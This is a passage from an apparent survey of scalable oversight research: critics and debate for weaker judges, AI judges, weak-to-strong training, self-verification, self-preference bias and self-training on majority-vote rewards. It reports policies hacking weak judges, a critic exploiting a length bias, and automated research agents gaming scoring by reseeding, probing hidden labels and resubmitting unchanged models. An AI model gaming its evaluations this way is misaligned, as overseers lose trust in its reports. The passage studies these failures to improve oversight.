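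Their own experiment tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge. One copy of a strong model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution. Another copy agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison set-up, called *consultancy*, the judge saw only the first copy's argument. The score in the table gives equal weight to the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.

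| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

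The last two differences could easily be due to chance. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's claims without checking them. Where the critic did help, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters because training rewards each wrong solution the judge accepts. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added almost no benefit.

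Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the size of the gain depended on the prompt. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points. But the result suggests a test to run before relying on a critic. The owners can use solved problems to check whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge verifies what it reads. They would then have to assume that both remain true on unsolved problems.

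### Debate between two models

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks a winner. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, which would make telling the truth a debater's best strategy.

In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. Elasky and colleagues point out that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. Some of the benefit therefore came from quoting evidence rather than from better reasoning about it. Quoting evidence is little help with the payment system, where the engineers can already see all the code.

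*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hidden evidence, on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Across all the experiments, 507 people gave their view before and after reading. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

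The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, so there was plenty of room for correction. An accuracy of 57.6% is also modest when there are only two possible answers. When the researchers combined weighted votes from several people who judged the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question. Accuracy there rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was far from statistically significant.

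AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall could be due to chance. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Discussion among the judges could therefore spread a mistake.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

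### Written principles and an AI judge

Anthropic's *constitutional AI*, from 2022, replaces many individual human ratings with a list of written principles. A model answers a request, criticises its answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. The developers train a reward model on these choices instead of the human choices used in RLHF. Training on a model's judgments is more broadly called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF).

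People can read and revise a list of principles much more easily than a million ratings. But to apply a principle such as "prefer the more secure program" correctly, the judge must itself be able to work out which program is more secure.

Tests on mathematics show how a policy can exploit that limit. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school math problems, using AI judges that saw no reference answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the acceptance rate for the smallest policy's test answers rose from 57% to 91%, while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. One accepted solution was correct until the last step, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

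Better judges were generally fooled less. It is unclear whether the judge's own quality or its lead over the policy matters more, because Wang tested only 12 combinations of judge and policy, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy. In a chain of supervisors, a good judge might be able to supervise a much stronger policy if quality matters more, but every step in the chain would have to be small if the lead matters more.

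In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved hard mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. The same policy learned to write critiques that persuade the judge a solution is wrong. The researchers knew the true answers but kept them out of training, except in a comparison run.

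| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for many training steps, whereas with the judge alone it fell while the reward kept rising. This stability is more useful than the gain itself, because developers who have no true answers can't see where the peak is and need a method that doesn't depend on stopping there. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner, but an extra round of argument made up for this.

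The critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge favoured long text. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also stopped the critic from explaining complicated faults. For example, a security fault spread across five functions might not fit.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The strong model may already have the knowledge it needs from earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate the task. It can then become more accurate than the weaker model, but it can also learn to copy the mistakes in the labels.

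The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with true labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 74%, and the same student trained on true labels 80%, the PGR is 0.7.

Anthropic later had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared findings. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task for both was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours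 and about $18,000.

The agents had far more working time and were free to invent methods, so this isn't a direct comparison of ability. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them use the test scores to guide their search. Some agents kept trying random starting points until one scored well. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

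Results on other tasks better show how useful the methods are. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. Another scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, but it gained only half a point, which could be due to chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it was one that had scored 0.78, so the production trial may not have tested the one that scored 0.97.

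The agents could make progress because a server compared the student's predictions with true labels. If people can't produce true labels for a harder task, they can't calculate a PGR for it. Anthropic hopes that methods found on tasks with known answers will also work on tasks without them, but the failure on code shows why this needs testing.

### Agents that repair other models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 a wider set of problems. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and revealing private information. For each kind, they trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time and tried to raise its scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark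 score fails to improve. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Each of the ten problems had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always reduced the misbehaviour in Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with a model. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over.

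For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts, so it benefited from luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no measurable difference.

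A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though it may have missed some. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts.

One trial came close to the plan of having each model help align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result needed only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, so the score is weaker evidence than the results on unseen benchmarks, and it covers only those ten problems.

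### When the helper has the same blind spots

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which each generation of agents helps to establish that the next is safe. The plan's supporters hope that if each step is small, the current generation will be able to do the research it requires. Bowkis and colleagues object that the agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment without intending any harm.

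Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. A helper trained this way may overlook the remaining mistakes when it checks its successor. Agents that share training data and methods may also repeat one another's errors, so a large body of research can contain less evidence than it seems to. If ten experiments support a safety claim and each has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion when those chances are independent. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is 10%.

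AI judges do share many errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated within juries made up of one kind of model. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

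Nine judges whose errors have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.95 are equivalent to about one independent judge, and at 0.7 they are equivalent to about 1.4. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong, and a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of them. The human label may have been the mistake in some of these cases, but in the rest the panel would have been little help in catching the error.

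The problem may be manageable for two reasons. The first is that human researchers share assumptions too, and science usually corrects them through further experiments. Bowkis and colleagues accept this but point out that a wrong safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. The second is that stronger judges have weaker biases. In the jury study, the smallest model changed its verdict 32% of the time when the order of the answers changed, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

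Another approach is to ask judges easier questions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has models work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can verify. This could avoid some blind spots in judging, but if both models miss a fault, they have no disagreement to resolve.

The owners of the payment system can measure part of the problem by planting, for example, 50 known security faults without telling the helper and counting how many it finds. If it finds 40, they have a rough estimate of how well it detects faults of those kinds. They should include faults that engineers usually miss, taken from past break-ins, because a helper trained on engineers' judgements is most likely to miss those as well. The estimate will not cover kinds of fault that nobody has discovered yet.

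## Testing whether a model can judge its own answers

Having a model check its own work is the cheapest option, but the model is more likely than any other checker to miss the kinds of errors it makes. Before the coding agent's owners rely on its judgement, they can measure how accurate that judgement is on tasks with known answers.

### The test

The agent writes eight programs for each of 100 new tasks. For each task, it picks the program that seems best and estimates the percentage chance that each program works. After that, the owners run the hidden tests on all 800 programs and calculate four quantities from the results.

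| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Share of all programs that pass | 52% |
| Coverage | Share of tasks where at least one of the eight programs passes | 74% |
| Selection accuracy | Share of tasks where the agent's pick passes | 63% |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the share that pass | 84% confident on average, but only 52% pass |

Random picks would succeed on about 52% of the tasks and a perfect judge on 74%. The agent's judgement therefore recovers half of the available gain:

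$$\frac{63 - 52}{74 - 52} = 0.5$$

Selection accuracy is hard to interpret without average accuracy and coverage. An agent whose programs nearly all work will usually pick a good one even if it picks at random. Coverage also grows with the number of attempts, so a fair comparison gives every agent the same number of attempts. Where answers are easy to match, such as whole numbers, the owners should also try a majority vote, which picks the most common answer without any judgement.

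### Stated confidence

A model is well *calibrated* if about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are in fact right, and the same holds at other levels. Suppose the agent's 800 programs divide up like this:

| Stated confidence | Programs | Programs that pass | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 260 | 65% |
| 80% | 250 | 115 | 46% |
| 60% | 150 | 41 | 27% |

The agent is overconfident by about 30 points at every level, but its confidence is still useful because the programs it rates higher pass more often. The owners can read "95%" as 65% on similar tasks. An agent that gave every program a confidence of 52% would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its ratings wouldn't help the owners choose between programs.

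*Mind the Gap*, a study of how much models gain by judging their own answers, found that every model gave 10 most often when scoring its own answers from 1 to 10. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can partly predict their own accuracy. Both findings fit the pattern in the table, where the numbers are too high but still carry some information.

### The generation-verification gap

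The owners could keep only the programs the agent accepts. Suppose half of 100 programs are correct, and the agent accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 40 correct programs and 15 wrong ones, so 73% of the kept programs are correct. If it accepted 80% of both kinds, it would keep 40 of each, and half would be correct, the same as before filtering.

In general, if a share $a$ of the answers are right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, the share of kept answers that are right is

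$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement the *generation-verification gap*. For a generator $g$ and a verifier $v$, it is

$$\text{gap}(g, v) = J(g \text{ filtered or reweighted by } v) - J(g)$$

where $J$ is average quality, such as the share of answers that are right. When a model judges its own answers, $g$ and $v$ are the same model. The gap in the example is 23 percentage points.

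A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a *relative gap*. For each question, they divide the gain by the difference between the best possible quality and the model's average quality, then average over the questions. The table shows results for the same judge with models of different accuracy, assuming all questions are equally hard.

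| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 points | 14% |
| 50% | 73% | 23 points | 45% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 points | 60% |

Song and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The main tests were 1,320 school mathematics questions from GSM8K and 5,000 harder ones from MATH. Each model gave 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. When the models wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computing used in the original training. The absolute gap showed no such trend. With nearly every judging method, small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B gained nothing, even though they got some questions right.

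The gap almost vanished on Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions. It stayed below one point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model that never learned a fact can neither state nor recognise it. *The Future of Facts* disputes that this holds for facts in general. Its experiments with invented facts showed a clear gap, but only when the model's exposure to a fact during training fell within a certain range.

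Only the largest models improved on small Sudoku puzzles, which is surprising because checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in. Qwen-2 72B went from 9% to 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models did not change. This suggests that a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

### The self-verification cliff

Jain's *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports a test like the owners' on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers, so marking is exact. With eight samples per problem, GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but picked a right answer for only 41.9%. It achieved 36% of the possible gain from choosing well, and Gemini-3.5-flash achieved 43%. Majority voting didn't close the gap between producing a right answer and picking one.

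GPT-5.4-mini found a right answer to 47 problems and picked a right answer for 36 of them. The shortfall of 11 problems is too large to be due to chance, but with so few problems its true size could plausibly be from about 6 to 20 percentage points. Any imperfect judge will also have some shortfall, because it can pick only from the right answers that were found and will miss some of them.

Jain concludes that the cliff widens with capability from the larger absolute shortfall of the stronger of the two generators. A comparison of two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The absolute shortfall can also grow when a model's judgement hasn't changed. Suppose a model's average accuracy rises from 10% to 30% and its coverage from 20% to 60%, and it recovers half of the possible gain both times. Its shortfall triples from 5 points to 15.

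Jain also found that a stronger judge from another model family did 3.5 points better than the generator at picking answers, and that a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. Those differences are only three problems and two problems, but Song and colleagues saw the same pattern on a much larger set of questions. When Qwen-2 72B filtered the answers of Qwen-2 0.5B on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 21.6 points, and when the small model filtered the large one's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

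### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

The cliff depends on how the model chooses among its answers, so Jain goes too far in calling it a structural ceiling on how far a model can improve itself. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models pick much better when they compare two of their answers side by side than when they score each answer separately.

The method has the model read two of its own solutions at a time and rate both from 1 to 10. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one. Every solution first takes part in a few comparisons. The method then pairs solutions with similar records, as in a chess tournament, because another comparison is most informative there. With 16 solutions, it needs at most 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

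| Task | Model | Success when scoring separately | Success when comparing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | GPT-OSS-20B | 66.1% | 73.3% |
| Contest programming (CodeContests) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 39.4% | 46.1% |
| Real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.3% | 33.3% |

The bug-fixing test is closest to what the coding agent does. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 bugs and chose among them without running any code. Always taking the first fix would have succeeded 26.3% of the time. Scoring the fixes raised that by 2 percentage points, and comparing them raised it by 7. Comparing also did better when both methods could make the same number of calls to the model, so extra computing doesn't explain the difference.

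Scoring often fails because too many answers get top marks. On one programming problem, the model gave 12 of its 16 solutions a score of 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow to pass. On another, the only correct solution scored 8 and a wrong one scored 10, but the correct solution won its side-by-side comparisons.

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) gives a more extreme example. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to one AIME problem, and only one reached the right answer. The model's own checks gave that solution the highest score, whereas a majority vote would have missed it. This shows that a model can sometimes recognize a correct answer that it almost never produces, but one chosen problem can't show how often this happens.

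### Errors in common

A model that misreads a question when answering it will often misread it again when checking its answer. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), a preprint, argues that repeated self-criticism can therefore make a model more confident without adding any information.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the same kind of gain as Song and colleagues. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge from a different model family. The more a judge's own solutions resembled those it was judging, the more often it accepted wrong answers.

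Training in reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3 models by an average of 35 points, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers, and they gained less from judging themselves. This may not conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that larger models gain more from self-judgement, because they tested older models without this training.

Lu and colleagues think that newer models gain little from a separate check because they already check while answering. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1–2% for older model families. These phrases don't prove that the model made a useful check, but if it did, the remaining mistakes are the ones its checks tend to miss.

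*Hard2Verify* (2025) examined how three strong models judged individual steps in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of other models. Claude Sonnet 4 approved nearly everything, regardless of which model had written it. Such a judge has $t$ and $f$ both close to 1 in the formula above, so filtering achieves almost nothing. It would still look accurate if most of the answers were right, so the owners should measure the gain from filtering as well as the share of correct verdicts.

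### Preference for its own style

A model may also favour its own answers because of how they are written. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. All three models favoured their own summaries over those by other models and people. GPT-4 also picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

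The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries. The better a version recognised them, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same pattern. When the researchers swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the one labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles. Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

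Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may be right to prefer its own answer. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the model's own answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B still chose its own answer in 44% of such cases on one set of tasks and 82% on another.

But if a judge couldn't answer a question, it may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 39% of its vote to its own inferior answers and about 32% to other models' inferior answers, so only about 7 points came from preferring its own answers.

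Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier experiments and found that about half of the reported biases were no longer statistically significant after this correction. The rest may still matter for stronger models. Among the Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaEval, the corrected bias was around zero for the three smallest, then rose with model size to 5, 9 and 12 points. This result covers one model family and one set of requests, and a panel of other models decided which answers were inferior.

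Evidence is also mixed on whether judges favour answers from models in their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found this preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested three families and found no such preference after controlling for question difficulty and answer quality.

### Order, length and wording

A judge's verdict can also depend on factors unrelated to authorship or quality, such as the order of the texts. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two texts, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. These models are old, but the juries of newer models described earlier still showed the effect, to a smaller degree. The remedy is to ask in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judgments needed for each comparison.

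*Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists the preference for long answers described earlier as another known bias, so the owners should check whether the agent's picks are longer than the programs and explanations it rejects. Longer checking doesn't necessarily help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, self-correction beyond a certain length went with lower accuracy.

The wording of the prompt can affect how well a model judges answers. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models judged proofs with 77% to 88% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to correct and flawed proofs. One alternative prompt lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3%, mostly by making it reject correct proofs. The owners should test the exact prompt they plan to use, and retest if they change it.

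### The dispute over self-correction

A model can also reread one answer and revise it, instead of choosing among several. Researchers call this *intrinsic self-correction* when the model gets no outside information, such as test results or a hint that the answer is wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning this way and sometimes did worse after trying.

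Earlier successes in self-correction had often relied on hidden help. For example, if the experimenter uses the answer key to stop the model as soon as it is right, the model cannot change a right answer to a wrong one. In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that such impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had led the field to overstate what self-correction could do.

Self-correction improves a model's score only if it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If reviewing its answers repairs half of the 20 wrong ones but spoils 15% of the 80 right ones, it gains 10 and loses 12, and its score falls to 78. A stronger model has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair, so at the same repair rate it must spoil a smaller share of its right answers to benefit.

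Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* The tasks included difficult reasoning questions from BBEH, expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and SAT, which asks for true or false values that make a long logical formula true. The table gives each change as a share of all the questions.

| Model and task | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy before and after |
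|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 32.5% | 2.1% | 34.6% → 65.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 17.9% | 0% | 75.6% → 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 12.8% | 13.3% | 35.0% → 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 10.6% | 9.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

The SAT results show that models can sometimes correct themselves without outside help. On the expert questions, however, rereading switched about a fifth of Gemini's answers between right and wrong, and the net gain could be due to chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse at Codenames, a word-clue game, where it replaced its first clue about 99% of the time. A model that changes nearly all its answers probably isn't judging them, so a high share of changed answers is a useful warning sign.

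Stav and colleagues didn't test whether using the same amount of computation to generate several new answers and vote among them would have helped more. Some of the gains may therefore come from attempting the problem again rather than from judging the first answer. They also didn't test long essays, summaries or programs, which are closer to most of what people ask models to do.

### Where self-checking works

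The clearest successes come from tasks where a right answer is much easier to check than to find. A model can check an answer to a SAT problem, for example, just by checking that each part of the formula holds. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction helped more on the kinds of BBEH question whose answers were easier to verify, with a correlation of 0.65, although language models rated how verifiable each kind was. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains in logic and mathematics than on questions that depend on knowledge.

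*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* objects to the general argument that checking is easier than solving, because that argument comes from the theory of computation and may not apply to a language model that mostly retrieves something similar to what it has seen before. The small models' failure to check a Sudoku grid supports this objection. The newer models' results on SAT suggest that the objection doesn't hold everywhere, so the owners have to test the particular model on the particular task.

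Running code or looking something up gives a model evidence it can't get by rereading its answer. Jin et al. (2026), in *ReVeal*, trained a model to write programs along with tests for them, run the tests and use the results. It kept improving its programs for more than 20 rounds, although its training had covered only three. The result of running a program on a test doesn't depend on the model's judgment, but the model still chooses the tests. If it misunderstands the request, the program and the tests can share that misunderstanding, so a wrong program can pass every test.

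The owners can reduce this risk by having someone who hasn't seen the program write a few tests from the original request. For factual claims, the agent can look for a supporting passage, and a program can at least confirm that the quoted passage exists.

Developers can also train a model to judge better if they have an answer key. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained some small Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge whether their own solutions were right. They then tested how accurately the models judged another model's solutions.

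| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The models trained only to judge also solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, using shorter reasoning. Training to solve improved judgement much less reliably, and it made the 3B model a worse judge than before. A new version of the agent may therefore solve more tasks without being better at recognising which of its programs work, so the owners should repeat the test for every version, especially before they use its verdicts as training data.

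## Training a model repeatedly on its own verdicts

When the coding agent uses its own judgement to choose among eight programs, a bad verdict spoils one task. If the owners train the agent on its verdicts, a bad verdict changes the agent that writes and judges the next batch of programs. Verdicts that are usually right could therefore improve the agent each round, but a consistent fault in them could also grow each round.

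### Where the reward comes from

These methods all repeat the same cycle. The model attempts many questions, something scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The methods differ in where the score comes from.

STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a model on its own attempts at problems, but keeps only those whose final answer matches an answer key. Since the key covers only final answers, attempts that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning are also kept.

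Self-rewarding language models, from Yuan and colleagues in 2024, train without an answer key. The model writes several answers to each request, scores them itself, and learns to prefer the ones it scored higher. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round. Later studies often reported gains, but Zhu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) that the same method has also made some models much worse.

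In 2025, several groups tried simpler scores. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning) rewards every answer that matches the most common one among the model's samples. It needs no answer key, so it can train on the test questions themselves. Other methods reward confidence, for example by giving a higher score when the model assigns high probabilities to the words it writes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) calls majority-vote and confidence scores *intrinsic* rewards because they come entirely from the model's own outputs and probabilities.

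| Method | What earns a reward | External signal |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | A final answer that matches the key | Yes, the key |
| Self-rewarding models | A high score from the model itself | None |
| TTRL and other majority-vote methods | Agreement with the model's most common answer | None |
| Confidence rewards | High probability or low uncertainty | None |
| Self-play with code execution | The result of running a program | Partial: the computer determines the result, but the model writes the tasks |

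### What a majority vote teaches

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. With enough samples, the most common answer is the correct one, and every answer that agrees with it earns a reward of 1. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, given earlier, multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by $e^{1/\lambda}$ and rescales. If $p$ is the current share of the majority answer, its new share is

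$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\lambda}}{p\,e^{1/\lambda} + 1 - p}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the share rises from 60% to 80%. On a second question, the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, and various other wrong answers the remaining 15% of the time, so the vote rewards the most common wrong answer.

| Round | First question: right answer | Second question: common wrong answer | Second question: right answer |
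|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 69% | 23% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 94% | 4% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.6% |

Real training moves only part of this distance in each round. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the majority answer's share still approaches 100% if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update raises its share. The first condition can fail when two answers have similar shares. With 64 samples, the right answer to the second question would still win the first vote about a third of the time.

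Now suppose a test has 70 questions like the first and 30 like the second.

| Measure | Before training | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 54% | 70% |
| A majority vote is right | 70% | 70% |
| At least one of eight answers is right | 99% | 70% |

Training concentrates the model's probability on answers it already preferred, which researchers call *sharpening*. Accuracy on single answers rises by 16 points, which is useful because one answer takes less compute than a vote. But a vote would have scored 70% before training, so the model has learned no new mathematics. It has also almost stopped giving right answers to the other 30 questions, and a better verifier could have picked those answers out.

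He et al. observed sharpening directly by training a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, and rewarding it for confidence. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether it was right or wrong. In the other three, the model's top answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The arithmetic above treats each question separately, but training on one question can affect others. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems where its most rewarded answer was usually wrong, its answers changed from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. Sharpening can therefore help on new questions even when the training rewards are wrong, as long as the model's preferences on the new questions are good.

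### Early gains, then collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority-vote rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 answers per question. They trained the model separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on competition problems outside those sets. Accuracy peaked at about double the starting level. For two of the training sets, this peak matched the accuracy reached by training with true answers.

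On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. The model's reward for agreeing with itself jumped at the same time. It had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Longer training on one of the other sets also led to a collapse.

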